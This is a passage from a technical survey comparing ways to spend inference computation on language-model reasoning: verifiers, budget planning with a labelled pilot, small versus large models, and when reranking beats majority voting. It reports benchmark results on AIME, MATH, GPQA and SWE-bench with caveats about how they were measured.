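Montgomery and colleagues compared the two kinds of verifier on AIME 2025 using equal amounts of computation. The discriminative system used weighted voting or a similar rule that penalizes answers with few supporting chains. It beat Heimdall, a generative verifier, by 6.1 points with 5 × 10¹⁵ operations and by 2.5 points with twice that. Heimdall did better only above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, slightly more than it takes to write 32 chains.

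The largest reported gap, 15.3 points at a time limit of 13.8 minutes, exaggerates the difference. The generative system needs 825 seconds, or 13.8 minutes, to write one chain and check it twice, so it had only one chain to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, when it could check four chains, the gap was 2.8 points.

Comparing chains with one another can be a more efficient use of computation than checking each one separately, as the equal-budget test of GenSelect showed earlier. But the best GenSelect results took 288 comparisons per problem, because choosing among 64 chains in groups of eight takes nine comparisons and the process was repeated 32 times. With DeepSeek-R1-0528, GenSelect solved about eight more problems out of 256 than voting did, which is roughly 9,200 comparisons for each additional right answer. That much computation makes sense for a difficult problem whose answer is valuable,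 but not for routine questions.

### Planning a budget from a labelled sample

Iyengar argues that no fixed rule for dividing computation works everywhere, and proposes a planner called SPLIT. SPLIT starts with a labelled pilot, usually 32 chains for each calibration task. From these it estimates how task difficulty varies, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, and how often the verifier makes each kind of error. It then predicts the success rate of every allowed combination of generators, chains and verifier calls or thresholds, and picks the best one within the budget.

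On unseen tasks, the planner came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

| Fixed rule | Setting | Loss with the rule | Loss with the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the strongest model | MATH | 12.35 | 0.54 |
| Use the most accurate model per unit of cost | MATH | 19.81 | 0.54 |
| Divide chains evenly among models | MATH | 16.73 | 0.54 |
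| Follow the exponents of Singhi and colleagues | MATH | 11.95 | 0.54 |
| Call one judge per chain | GPQA | 2.58 | 0.02 |
| Call nine judges per chain | GPQA | 3.84 | 0.02 |
| Accept scores above 0.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.62 | 0.33 |
| Use no verifier | SWE-bench Verified | 3.58 | 0.33 |

The largest losses are partly artificial because the MATH tests used a simulated verifier and included budgets too small for even one chain from the 70-billion-parameter model. With those budgets, always using the strongest model produced no answers, while the planner sampled three chains from an 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of problems. A sensible developer would also have switched to the smaller model. On programming problems with real tests, the strongest-model rule lost 0.94 points and the planner lost 0.62, a difference that was not statistically significant. Iyengar also applied Singhi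 and colleagues' exponents well beyond their original purpose of dividing one generator's budget between chains and checks.

The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the options. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, but most of each error was common to all the options. A version of the planner that used the same verifier error rates for every software fault lost 2.36 points on SWE-bench Verified. The per-task budgets do not include the labelled pilot, which a developer also has to run.

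Stopping at the first accepted chain saves computation without elaborate planning. On the programming problems, it matched the planner's success rate with 5% to 25% less of the budget. Using the saved computation on unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 points.

### A larger model or one longer chain

Huang and colleagues compared sampling and search from a small model with switching to larger ones. They used six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and 210 problems from AIME and MATH-500. Their system learned as it went along which option to use for each problem. When they set it to favor accuracy, it produced these results:

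| Options available | Accuracy (%) | Cost (trillions of equivalent operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model, with sampling and search | 48.1 | 27 |
| All six models, without sampling or search | 47.9 | 1,925 |
| All six models, with sampling and search | 57.4 | 1,375 |

The smallest model with a verifier matched a choice among all six models at about one seventieth of the cost. Memory traffic probably explains much of the gap. Generating one token in each of 64 chains with the 0.6-billion-parameter model takes about as many operations as generating one token with the 32-billion-parameter model. But that step requires loading only 0.6 billion parameters for all 64 small-model chains, compared with 32 billion for a single large-model chain. A busy server can load the weights once for many users, which would narrow the gap.

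The highest accuracy also required access to the larger models. The verifier was a process reward model (PRM) that could guide the search step by step, so the result does not show what chain-level reranking alone would achieve.

The evidence on single longer chains is less direct. Montgomery and colleagues cut off the reasoning of their 32-billion-parameter generator at different lengths, up to 16,384 tokens. With 32 chains per problem, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose roughly with the logarithm of the length, and weighted voting stayed ahead of majority voting throughout. They did not compare several short chains with one long chain at equal total tokens, for example 32 chains of 512 tokens with one of 16,384, so their results do not show which is the better use of the same computation.

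Longer reasoning and repeated sampling can be combined, since QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-0528 already write long chains and still gained from voting and selection. Sampling chains in parallel adds less delay than lengthening a single chain. Four parallel chains took only 6% longer than one in the timings above, while a chain four times as long would take at least four times as long.

### When reranking is a poor buy

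Majority voting is usually right on easy problems, and when it is, a verifier can only match it or do worse. On GSM8K problems where most of the sampled chains were correct, Korman's inverse reasoning model chose correctly less often than the vote did. Singhi and colleagues found that generative verification helped most on the hardest MATH problems, with a relative improvement over voting of up to 30%.

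Reranking cannot help on problems the generator never solves. In Iyengar's programming tests, increasing the budget 64-fold raised success only from 2.9% to 15.3%, because most of the problems were never solved by any generator. A second model often fails on the same problems, so mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH added only 1.6 points, while independent failures would have added about 5 points.

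A verifier that is no better than the vote adds computation without improving accuracy. This can happen even with a large verifier. In the GenSelect comparison, the 72-billion-parameter ORM was less accurate than the vote, although it was more than twice as large as the generator.

Small tests can easily miss such a failure. Suppose weighted voting and majority voting give different results on 10% of problems, with weighted voting right on 6% and majority voting right on the other 4%. An AIME paper has 15 problems, but a developer would need about 1,000 labelled problems for this two-point gain to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance.
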